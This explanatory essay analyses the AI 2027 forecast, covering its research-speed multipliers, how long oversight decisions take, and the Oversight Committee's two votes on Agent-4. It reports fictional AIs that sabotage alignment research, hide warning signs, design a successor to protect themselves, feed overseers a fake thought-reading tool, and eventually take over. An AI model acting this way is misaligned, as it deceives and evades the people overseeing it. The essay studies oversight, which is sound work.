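# Research speed and the time needed for oversight decisions in the AI 2027 scenario

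## The scenario and its argument about time

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a forecast written as a story. It starts in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants and runs month by month to December 2027, when AI systems far exceed the best humans at every cognitive task. The plot centers on a feedback loop in which a company uses its AIs to do AI research, producing better AIs that do the research faster. By September 2027, the company makes a year's worth of progress in its algorithms every week. The people who oversee it, in the company and in the US government, still make decisions through memos, meetings, briefings and votes. This mismatch is the basis for an argument that oversight of very fast AI research will fail because there is too little time for it.

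### Who wrote it, and how firmly they meant it

Five people wrote the scenario and published it on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a shorter forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021 and then worked at OpenAI. He broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel to his forecast, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, worked on it full time with him. Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, supplied the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

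The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They call the result their "best guess" and say that they aimed for accuracy and were not recommending anything. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that on the large questions (how fast AI improves, whether it turns out misaligned, how far the government involves itself) the team tried to write down what it thought most likely. The story also needed details, and the team knew that any particular one would probably turn out wrong. A reader can therefore take the government's growing involvement as a forecast, while the leaked memo and the date of a committee's vote are closer to illustration.

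The year in the title of *AI 2027* has caused confusion. It was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, which they take to be AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks). Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of AGI, were later because the forecasts have a long tail of later years. A note the authors added on 22 November 2025 says that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their mode at publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 in April 2025. By January 2026 they had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035.

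They have since moved back. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put real progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised that to between 70 and 90%. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and lose its human ones than have the world's best human team and no AI.

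The argument about time depends less on the year than on the speed of progress. In the scenario, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks in one year. AI 2027 presents this pace as roughly a median guess that could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, so the same events might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

### The companies and the models

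AI 2027 uses an invented company, OpenBrain, as the leading American AI company to avoid singling out a real one. Its chief Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also invented. From mid-2026, DeepCent leads a collective into which the Chinese state gradually merges the country's best researchers. The other companies start out three to nine months behind OpenBrain. By autumn 2027, DeepCent is two months behind, partly because of the theft of one of OpenBrain's models.

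OpenBrain's models carry numbers:

- Agent-1, in use inside the company by early 2026, is a strong programmer and a poor long-range planner, and with it OpenBrain's algorithms improve half as fast again.
- Agent-2, from January 2027, is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, and it is the model that China steals.
- Agent-3, from March 2027, writes code better than any human, and does it faster and more cheaply; it is not plotting against anyone, but it tends to produce whatever looks good to its overseers.
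- Agent-4, from September 2027, is better at AI research than any human even when a single copy runs at human speed, and it secretly works against the company's intentions.
- Agent-5, from November 2027 in the darker of the story's two endings, is a successor that Agent-4 designs to protect Agent-4.

When OpenBrain's own researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, they circulate a memo, and someone leaks it to the *New York Times*. The government responds by setting up the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and officials, which votes in October 2027 on whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the work continues, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of AI, and humans narrowly keep control. The authors wrote the race ending first because it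 seemed more plausible to them.

### Two clocks

Calendar time is the days and weeks in which people travel, sleep, meet and vote. The scenario also measures time by algorithmic progress, using the AI R&D progress multiplier (the "multiplier"). This is the number of weeks of progress without AI help that equal one week with it. When OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, it makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would have made in a week and a half without it.

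The multiplier counts only better algorithms and leaves out the gains from buying more computing power, which account for about half of AI progress at the scenario's start. It already includes the time that experiments take to run, so slow experiments are not a reason to discount it further. It is also relative to the pace of human research, including any slowdown from diminishing returns. *AI 2027* gives the example of a training cost that halves every year under human research. A multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but if human researchers would have hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, the AIs would hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

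Research time is calendar time multiplied by the multiplier: how long unaided humans would have needed for the same algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 50,

7 calendar days × 50 = 350 days of research time,

which is the scenario's "year every week" in round numbers. If the multiplier changes along the way, the days have to be added up one at a time. OpenBrain's goes from 25 in August 2027 to about 50 in September. A decision that took 30 days while the figure climbed steadily between those two values would span 30 × 37.5 = 1,125 days of research time, or about three years.

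Thinking speed, unlike the research multiplier, measures how fast one copy of an AI reads, writes and reasons compared with a human. The two are easy to confuse because both are about 50 for Agent-4. In March 2027, however, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed, but its multiplier is only 4 because coding is just one part of research and the other parts hold it back. In the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose an average thinking speed of 200 for Agent-5, so half a calendar year contains 200 × 0.5 = 100 years of life inside the collective of its copies. Those 100 years measure how much thinking and talking the copies do, not how much algorithmic progress they make.

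Decision time is the calendar time from the first warning sign to an enforced decision. It covers five steps: noticing the sign, reporting it, convening the responsible people, deciding, and enforcing the decision. The decision window is the calendar time in which a decision can still change the outcome. Oversight is in time when decision time is shorter than the decision window.

The theft of Agent-2 shows how a decision can come too late. The active part of the operation, from the first compromised server to the last stolen fragment, takes less than two hours, which is the time available to prevent it. The thieves take the model out in pieces through about 25 servers, and although they limit the traffic from each server to avoid a visible spike, a piece needs only a couple of minutes to leave. An AI that monitors network traffic detects an odd transfer and alerts the company's leaders,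 who tell the White House. The President eventually authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but China already has the model by then. The thieves' method determines how much time there is to act in this case, while the multiplier determines it in the argument about research.

Suppose some dangerous change is a fixed amount of research away, say one year's worth at the unaided human pace. The window is then one year divided by the multiplier:

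| Multiplier | When OpenBrain reaches it | Research time in a seven-day decision | Window if the danger is one year of research away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Early 2026 | 10.5 days | 243 days |
| 10 | June 2027 | 70 days | 36.5 days |
| 50 | September 2027 | 350 days | 7.3 days |

A committee that always needs two weeks to decide finishes months early in the first row and a week late in the last.

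Three more terms describe ways to regain time. A developer's lead is the number of months it is ahead of its nearest rival, and so how long it could stop without being overtaken. OpenBrain's lead in October 2027 is two months. A standing rule is a decision made in advance that takes effect when some condition is met, without a meeting. The scenario has something close to one in August 2027, when officials and the company agree on an emergency system to shut down data centres where anything suspicious turns up. The system is a standing rule if it can take effect before anyone meets. A waiting period is a fixed number of calendar days that must pass before a developer may use a new model for a given purpose.

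### The argument in five steps

In the scenario, worried researchers tell the Oversight Committee that everything is moving too fast, "with years of progress happening in weeks." *AI 2040* (2026), the follow-up by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, makes a similar argument about governments. Whereas the earlier work was a prediction, *AI 2040* recommends a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan lists governments' "inadequate time to grapple with policy" among the problems that a slower pace would ease. Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

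Written out with M for the multiplier and T for decision time in calendar days, the argument runs:

1. AI research runs M times faster than it would without AI.
2. Oversight bodies need roughly T calendar days to notice a problem, report it, convene, decide and enforce the decision.
3. Danger grows with research time, so about M × T days' worth of change happens during each decision.
4. Nobody shortens T, lowers M or stops the work while the decision is being made.
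5. So decisions come too late.

The fifth line is meant to follow from the other four. A decision is late whenever T is longer than the window, which is the research time to the danger divided by M. If T stays fixed and M keeps rising, the decision will eventually be late for any danger a finite amount of research away, unless progress reaches its limits first.

The argument about time does not depend on the related claims that humans cannot understand the AIs' research, however long they have, or that the AIs produce more of it than humans can read. Even a committee that had read and understood all of it would take T days to act.

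The argument's premises can be checked one at a time. The first can be measured, and Anthropic's figures from 2026 can now be compared with the scenario's own modelling. The second can be checked against how long real decision-making bodies took under pressure, in the Cuban Missile Crisis and in two episodes at OpenAI, and against the legal deadlines for telling governments about dangerous AI. A thought experiment in which a century of events happens in a decade, while institutions keep their usual pace, bears on the third. The fourth is the only one that the slowdown ending directly contradicts, and it can also be tested against markets that halt trading automatically and Anthropic's waiting periods for new models.

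## How AI 2027 sets the speed of research

The argument about time depends on how large the multiplier M is. *AI 2027* assigns M a value at each stage of its story, and a companion forecast explains where the larger values come from.

### The multiplier month by month

These are the scenario's figures for OpenBrain, with the research time that each one implies:

| When | Multiplier | Main model | Research time in one calendar day | Research time in a 30-day month |
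|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 | 1.5 days | 45 days |
| January 2027 | 3 | Agent-2 | 3 days | 90 days |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 | 4 days | 120 days |
| June 2027 | 10 | Agent-3 | 10 days | 300 days |
| August 2027 | 25 | Agent-3 | 25 days | 750 days (2.1 years) |
| September 2027 | 50 | Agent-4 | 50 days | 1,500 days (4.1 years) |

OpenBrain's research multiplier takes about a year to double from 1.5 to 3, and about a month to double from 25 to 50. Between March and September 2027 it doubles roughly every seven weeks. Until August, the increase comes without a new numbered model, as OpenBrain trains Agent-3 in the research skills it lacked at first. DeepCent, working from the stolen Agent-2, has reached a multiplier of 10 by then.

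In June, OpenBrain's human researchers go home to sleep and "wake up to another week worth of progress". At a multiplier of 10, the AIs do a little over three days of research in an eight-hour night and need about 17 hours to do a week's worth, so the phrase describes the gap between working days better than a night's sleep. The researchers respond by working longer hours, in shifts around the clock. Research would slow by half without them, but the AIs often answer their suggestions with a report that they tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. A committee that met once a week at this stage would have 70 days of new research to consider each time.

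### Four milestones and the gaps between them

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that an AI codes better than any human in March 2027, and estimate how long the remaining steps to superintelligence would take. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need with the same computers but no AI help, and how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone: median (80% interval) |
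|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a separate 15% chance of zero |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for the whole of AI research | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
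| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

The forecast and the story do not match exactly. OpenBrain's multiplier in March is 4 in the story and 5 in the forecast. In the story, Agent-4, the superhuman AI researcher, arrives in September with a multiplier of 50, but the forecast puts that milestone in August with a multiplier of 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their estimates after they had fixed the scenario's dates, and a footnote in *AI 2027* calls the 4 an "uncertain best guess".

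AI 2027 considers four possibilities for the gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher. It gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, so there is no gap. There is a 25% chance that the AI needs only some new training without much more computing power, which would take humans about two years. There is a 30% chance that the training needs much more computing power, so humans would first have to find more efficient algorithms. In the remaining 30%, humans would first have to solve a scientific problem, such as the large amount of data an AI needs to learn something new. AI 2027 expects either of the last two cases to take humans about five years.

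The 19 years come from a formula. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of all the research ever done on AI algorithms makes AI researchers better by a fixed factor. They suppose that humans will have done 10 years' worth, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matches a median OpenBrain researcher, and that five more years' worth would bring it level with the best. The total has then grown by a factor of 1.5. They define a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median, so the total has to grow by 1.5 twice more:

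15 × 1.5 × 1.5 − 15 = 18.75 years.

The result is very sensitive to the five-year guess. If getting from the median to the best took ten years, the factor would be 2, and the answer would be 20 × 2 × 2 − 20 = 60 years. This is why the interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years. The same formula, applied to a further jump about one and a half times as large, gives the 95 years. The interval for that estimate extends to a million years, which the authors think is probably too high.

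The simulation then converts human-only time into calendar time by dividing it by the multiplier, which climbs exponentially from one milestone's value to the next. In the 19-year gap, the first year of research goes at a multiplier of 25 and takes about 15 days, while the last goes at 250 and takes a day and a half. Adding up all 19 years gives

19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln 10 ≈ 0.30 calendar years,

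where ln 10 is the natural logarithm of the tenfold rise in the multiplier. This agrees with the simulation's own median of 0.3 years. The same sum squeezes the 95 years into 0.16 years, or about eight weeks, which also agrees. The first gap takes about 0.3 years too, once the 15% chance of no gap has lowered its median from 4 years to about 3.4.

The three medians add up to roughly nine months, the same as the time from March to December 2027 in the story. The median total time is longer, at 13 months, because a single slow step delays everything after it. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

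The multipliers in the story are at least consistent with this method. If OpenBrain's multiplier rises exponentially between the dates in the first table, the company completes about 4.4 years' worth of research between March and August 2027, close to the 4 years that the forecast requires for that step.

Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who expected a slower pace. Four of them estimated the first gap at 0.55 years instead of 0.3, and three estimated the second at one year. The simulation varies the human-only times from run to run but keeps the multipliers fixed at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, as if they were known exactly. The published intervals, though wide, are therefore too narrow. The simulation also leaves out growth in computing power, which would shorten the times.

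### Why 300,000 fast copies give only a 50-fold speed-up

In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking at about 50 times human speed. Together they do as many hours of thinking as 15 million people. However, algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster, because the copies have to test their ideas on OpenBrain's computers, and the company does not have enough computing power for 15 million researchers. A researcher who thinks 50 times faster has a fiftieth as much computing power for each hour of thought, and spends much of that time waiting for results.

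Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the effect for a slightly weaker system, the superhuman AI researcher, which works 30 times faster than the best humans and in 30 times their numbers. They build up its multiplier in four steps:

- Speeding up every researcher 30 times multiplies progress by 7. They guess that research with a tenth of the computing power would go at 40% of its normal pace, and extend this to 22% for a thirtieth of the power. Since 22% of 30 is 6.6, they round to 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, and so a factor closer to 8.)
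- Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by another 3. The extra researchers can design experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early, but they all share the same computers.
- Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5.
- Copies of one model have the same blind spots, which cuts progress roughly in half.

Together these come to about 26. Another estimate, based on a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, came to 24, so AI 2027 uses 25. Multiplying separate guesses for each way AI could help, such as wasting fewer experiments or choosing better ones, gave 417, which was set aside because it felt too high. The same method gave a more believable 5.8 for the superhuman coder, and the 5 used there came from that estimate.

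Little evidence supports these inputs. The 40% began with an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it because they thought research at the leading companies depends more on computing power. The skill factor rests on answers from eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The estimates of 26 and 24 both use that factor, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

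If the rule about computing power also holds for Agent-4, thinking 50 times faster multiplies progress by only about 10 (21% of 50). The remaining factor of 5 has to come from the number of copies and their skill, so it is a coincidence that Agent-4's thinking speed and its progress multiplier are both about 50.

Beyond this point, the forecast relies on "research taste", meaning the ability to choose the right experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The authors' eight friends thought that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 3.25 times faster, through better taste alone, than one staffed by its median researchers. Two jumps of that size give a factor of about 10, which takes the multiplier from 25 to 250. A further factor of 8 takes it to 2,000. Both steps assume that taste can keep improving well beyond the best humans, which nobody has yet observed.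 In support of this assumption, AI 2027 argues that the differences between people show no sign of levelling off at the top.

### What a 30-day decision contains

The 1,125 days of research time in a 30-day decision, made while the multiplier climbs from 25 to 50, do not mean that AI becomes three years more advanced in every sense. The qualifications that the authors attach to the multiplier change the figure a good deal:

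| Qualification | What the 30 days contain |
|---|---|
| None | 1,125 days of algorithmic research |
| Counting computing power as well as algorithms | About 580 days of total AI progress |
| Only two years of gains remain | 730 days, used up by day 22 |
| New ideas need a three-week training run | About 260 days of research that can be in a finished new model |
| The pace is five times slower | 225 days |
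| The pace is five times faster | 5,625 days (15 years) |

The multiplier leaves out the half of AI progress that comes from adding computing power, which AI does not speed up in the scenario. *AI 2027* therefore says that a multiplier of 10 speeds up total progress about fivefold. In the example, the average multiplier of 37.5 applies to only half of progress, so the overall speed-up is about 19-fold, and the committee still lets more than a year and a half of progress go by.

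Diminishing returns can help the committee more, because fast AIs also run out of improvements sooner. *AI 2027* says that OpenBrain "will therefore soon be up against the limits of the Agent-4 paradigm", meaning the model's general design. If only two years of gains were left in that design, the AIs would exhaust them in about three weeks and make no further gains during the last week of the committee's deliberations. Progress would resume once the AIs found a new design, which they do by November in the race ending.

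Even without a hard limit, a year of research time does not always produce the same amount of progress. The human-only times grow from 4 years to 19 and then 95 partly because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Three years of research time would cover about three quarters of the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher, a sixth of the next gap, and about a thirtieth of the one after that. A committee that wanted to know how far the AI had advanced during its deliberations would need to know both how much research time had passed and which gap the AI was in.

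Training time also slows progress. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, training Agent-4 takes about three weeks on a large part of OpenBrain's computers. An idea that the AIs find on day 10 of the committee's 30 therefore could not be included in a model trained from scratch by day 30, so only the first nine days of research count toward such a model. But this delay protects the committee less than it seems to, because OpenBrain updates its models almost continuously from Agent-2 onward, and an improvement that works on an existing model can take effect without a full training run.

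The biggest qualification is that, according to AI 2027, the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. If the whole difference lies in the multiplier, and a danger is one year of research away, the committee has about 10 days at the average multiplier of 37.5. At a fifth of that multiplier it has 49 days, which is enough for a 30-day decision. At five times the multiplier it has two days. The range therefore includes cases in which an ordinary committee would decide in time and cases in which no committee could.

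### Steps that AI cannot speed up

The best-known objection to such large multipliers is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If some share of the work stays at its old pace, the whole job can speed up by at most a factor of one divided by that share. A task that takes up 10% of researchers' time and that AI cannot speed up would cap the multiplier at 10. A multiplier of 50 requires such tasks to make up less than 2% of the work, and a multiplier of 2,000 requires less than 0.05%.

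Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law assumes the job stays the same, while better researchers would do a different job. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up at all, the law appears to limit progress to twice its old pace. But if AI picks better experiments and researchers learn ten times as much from each one, progress is at least ten times faster, even though each experiment takes as long to carry out as before.

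*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes this reply. It points out that besides choosing and running experiments, AI researchers collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and check for safety. Doing one of these tasks very well does not make up for being slow at all the others. The author also expects AI to learn to choose good experiments well after it has learned to carry them out, too late for this skill to help in the early stages of the speed-up.

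In the discussion below the essay, a reader named Ryan pointed out that a superhuman AI researcher can, by definition, do the best human researcher's whole job 30 times faster. Even if it were only as good as a human at the ten tasks hardest to automate, it would finish them 30 times sooner, so Amdahl's law would not limit the overall speedup. The essay's author accepted this and said the essay's objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. The author still disagreed about the stage before full automation. Humans might need longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland expect to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, the author thought, or the coder might speed up research by less than five times.

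If this narrower objection is right, the multiplier still reaches 25 and above, but it stays in single digits for longer first. This matters for oversight because, at a multiplier of 5, a danger that is one year of research away at normal speed leaves 73 days to act, which is enough for a 30-day decision. Institutions would also have more time to prepare for the faster stage.

### Computing power and diminishing returns

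Ryan thought the shortage of computing power was a more serious problem for the scenario than Amdahl's law. The AIs may do every task quickly and still have to wait for their experiments. On this view, the multiplier depends on how much more a better researcher can learn from the same computers. Ryan guessed that the scenario's multipliers are too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, so that the two errors partly cancel and the takeoff is somewhat slower than the scenario's.

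Researchers often put this disagreement in terms of *r*, the number of times the value of AI's research work doubles each time total research effort doubles. Without new computers, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The assumptions behind the 19-year estimate imply an *r* of about 4, because total effort grows by a factor of 1.5 (0.6 doublings) while the value of the research grows about fivefold (2.3 doublings).

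Others have estimated much lower values. Tom Davidson, who published an economic model of AI takeoff in 2023, put *r* at 2 in 2022 and had lowered it to 1.2 by the time of the takeoff forecast. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in work for the research group Epoch, argued that the need for computing power and data probably keeps *r* near or below 1. They expected AI-driven research to improve efficiency less than tenfold before slowing down.

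Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that Davidson mostly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old result. In their view, this misses abilities that the old algorithms could not have reached with any amount of compute. Their example is the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubles *r* to allow for this, but they think the adjustment is too small. Neither side can measure the quantity directly, so the choice between 1.2 and 4 is largely a matter of judgement.

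The choice of research speed greatly affects how much progress occurs during an oversight decision. Davidson gave even odds that full automation of AI research would produce three years of normal progress in one year. At that average rate, 90 days of progress would occur during a 30-day decision, compared with about 580 days of total progress in the scenario's example.

### Revisions since publication

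In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast, which estimates when the superhuman coder arrives. Part of that forecast uses a curve for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Each doubling on the curve takes less time than the one before, so the length reaches infinity at a definite date. titotal objected that the forecast's authors had given little justification for this shape, and that it led to an early arrival almost regardless of the starting point. titotal also pointed out that a graph published with the scenario did not show the actual model's output.

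Later notes in *AI 2027* support some of this. A July 2025 note reports that revisions had made the median arrival of the superhuman coder a year and a half later, and a December note corrects a mistake in the graph. The team kept the accelerating curve, reasoning that the trend has to shoot upward at some point because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has no longest task. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's dates matched the median of its lead author, Kokotajlo, when the team began writing, but that his median had moved later by the time they finished. A later start would delay every row of the multiplier table but would not by itself make any of the multipliers smaller.

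In December 2025, the authors also added a disclaimer to the takeoff forecast, saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there is not enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. On December 31, they announced a replacement for both forecasts, the AI Futures Model. It models the automation of coding, then of research taste, and then the period in which AIs improve themselves without human help. Unlike the old simulation, it accounts for growth in computing power.

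The new model's forecast for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old one's, mainly because it included a smaller AI speedup of research before that point. It also produced a much wider variety of takeoffs. In some runs, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration dies down until more computing power arrives. The fastest runs usually require research taste to improve so quickly that it keeps accelerating progress on its own.

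With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the full automation of coding. Lifland raised this to 30% to allow for factors outside the model, such as AI improving the design and production of chips, and gave a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors' median estimate for this gap was about one year. Kokotajlo considered the new model the best available but trusted it less on the speed of takeoff than on dates.

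The 2026 updates mostly moved the dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The automated coder is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

The main evidence came from the independent evaluator METR, which measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Both forecasters had previously thought this length was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now estimated a doubling time of four months, and Lifland four and a half. After being impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an automated coder from tasks that take a human three years to tasks that take one year.

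Anthropic's own measurements from 2026 can be used to check the lowest multipliers in the scenario. Nobody has yet measured multipliers of 25 or 50, and the argument for them still depends on the small surveys and the disputed value of *r*.

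## The Oversight Committee's two votes in October 2027

By October 2027, OpenBrain's research multiplier is at least 50, and the Oversight Committee has to decide whether the company may keep using Agent-4. *AI 2027* gives two versions of this decision, with the same evidence, people and research speed. Both votes split 6–4, but two members switch sides between versions, reversing the result. Oversight fails in only one version, so research speed alone does not explain the failure.

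### From the August talks to the vote

The government starts to plan for a rogue AI before Agent-4 exists. In August, the President wonders whether the AIs are on America's side and whether they can safely be connected to military command systems. OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient. Most of the White House's planning is about China, including how to give OpenBrain other American companies' computers if America's lead shrinks, and how to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort.

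A much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. They think this is unlikely. The intelligence agencies mainly fear that such an AI would escape and seek a foreign adversary's protection. Nobody is sure how to prevent that, but the officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres "where anything suspicious is detected". Diplomats also ask whether America and China could halt research together if someone found evidence of AIs going rogue.

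In September, OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to test Agent-4, and Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment research. Noise should make an AI worse, so the result suggests that Agent-4 has been using some of its ability to sabotage the research. Probes that monitor activity inside the model also show copies of Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover when their tasks give them no reason to. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and either finding alone could be one of the unexplained quirks common in AI. The company's alignment researchers put the evidence together in an internal memo.

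A series of tense meetings follows. The safety team wants the company to stop using Agent-4 until the team has finished more tests, and to have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In Lifland's retelling on AXRP, the company decided to keep going, and someone quit and leaked the memo only after that. The company therefore makes the first decision about Agent-4 before the government is involved.

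The leak to the *New York Times* comes in October. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team, and foreign leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House already fears that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. It considers replacing the CEO but backs down when employees protest. It also expands its existing contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee.

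The worried researchers then brief the committee and ask it to end all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Before the committee votes, the CEO, pretending to be neutral, suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

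Nobody uses the emergency shutdown system during these two months. If it had worked automatically, it could have stopped Agent-4 on the day the probes raised the alarm. The vague trigger may partly explain why it did not. If "anything suspicious" covered every alarm from an unreliable probe, the system would keep halting research, and the company would soon find a way around it. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, the companies had already ignored their early AI lie detectors because of false alarms. The officials had also been thinking mainly about an AI that escapes, whereas Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain and runs its cybersecurity. Slower research would not have fixed the vague trigger or the officials' focus on escape.

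### How long the decision takes

The story dates these events only by month, so the table gives the shortest and longest possible gaps between them. It uses a research speed multiplier of 50 for September and 70 for October. The October figure is the story's multiplier for Agent-4 when a safer model replaces it.

| From | To | Shortest | Longest | Research time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning sign | Internal memo | Same day | 29 days | 0 to 4.0 years |
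| Internal memo | End of the leadership meetings | Same day | 29 days | 0 to 4.0 years |
| Internal memo | Leak | 1 day | 60 days | 50 days to 9.9 years |
| Leak | Vote | Same day | 30 days | 0 to 5.8 years |
| First warning sign | Vote | 1 day | 60 days | 50 days to 9.9 years |

The subpoenas, the creation of the committee, the briefing and the CEO's compromise all have to fit into the 30 days or less between the leak and the vote.

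The shortest times are not believable, since a series of meetings and a round of employee protests take more than a day. The longest are probably too long, because in the slowdown ending OpenBrain vets several dozen outside researchers, questions old copies of Agent-4, shuts down Agent-4 and trains a replacement, all between the vote and the end of October. If that work takes at least two weeks, the vote happens by 17 October, at most 16 days after the leak, or about three years of research time. The same limit applies to the race ending, because the two endings share every event up to the vote.

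The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario that keeps the same timeline, gives more precise dates. Researchers circulate the memo at the end of September, and a whistleblower leaks it on 10 October. After a week of tests, the President orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 late in the month. The order therefore comes 17 to 31 days after the memo, which is 3.3 to 5.9 years of research time at a multiplier of 70.

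These delays are long in research time but shorter than the decision window. In the race ending, December 2027 is "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of keeping control. Lifland likewise told AXRP that the point of no return came in late 2027 or at the end of the year. The window therefore closes 92 to 121 days after the first warning sign, and the committee votes within 60 days of that sign. Even in the race ending, the committee decides at least 61 days before the window closes, but it makes the wrong decision.

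### The vote to continue

After the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes. It changes the Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique. The warning signs disappear only because Agent-4 has become more cautious, but the company's leaders are easily convinced that they have dealt with the risk.

Agent-4's main job is now to design its successor, Agent-5. Its 300,000 copies think 60 times as fast as a human, while OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers with the right clearance and experience, helped by copies of Agent-3. In November, "after some debate", OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally, between one and 60 days after the vote. At a constant multiplier of 70, that interval would equal 70 days to 11.5 years of research time, and the multiplier is still rising.

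The alignment team keeps writing urgent memos, which the company ignores. Agent-5 also begins to control what the committee learns. It makes sure no evidence appears that would lead the members to stop, and produces evidence that reassures them. For example, it builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives the right answer in every test but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless.

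In the story, the members are easy to persuade partly because they "already decided things were probably fine months ago". This does not fit the story's calendar, since the vote was in October and the passage describes November. At most 60 days have passed, and probably only a few weeks. The phrase may be a slip, but it affects how reasonable the committee looks. Its members take the quiet since the vote as a sign that Agent-4 is safe, and a few quiet weeks are much weaker evidence of that than several months would be, especially when the AI knows it is under suspicion.

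The President gets another chance to stop in November. DeepCent is now three months behind, and Chinese researchers have convinced their leader that the AIs may be misaligned. The Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and most of the American public supports negotiating. The President nods when OpenBrain's leaders ask him, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race continues.

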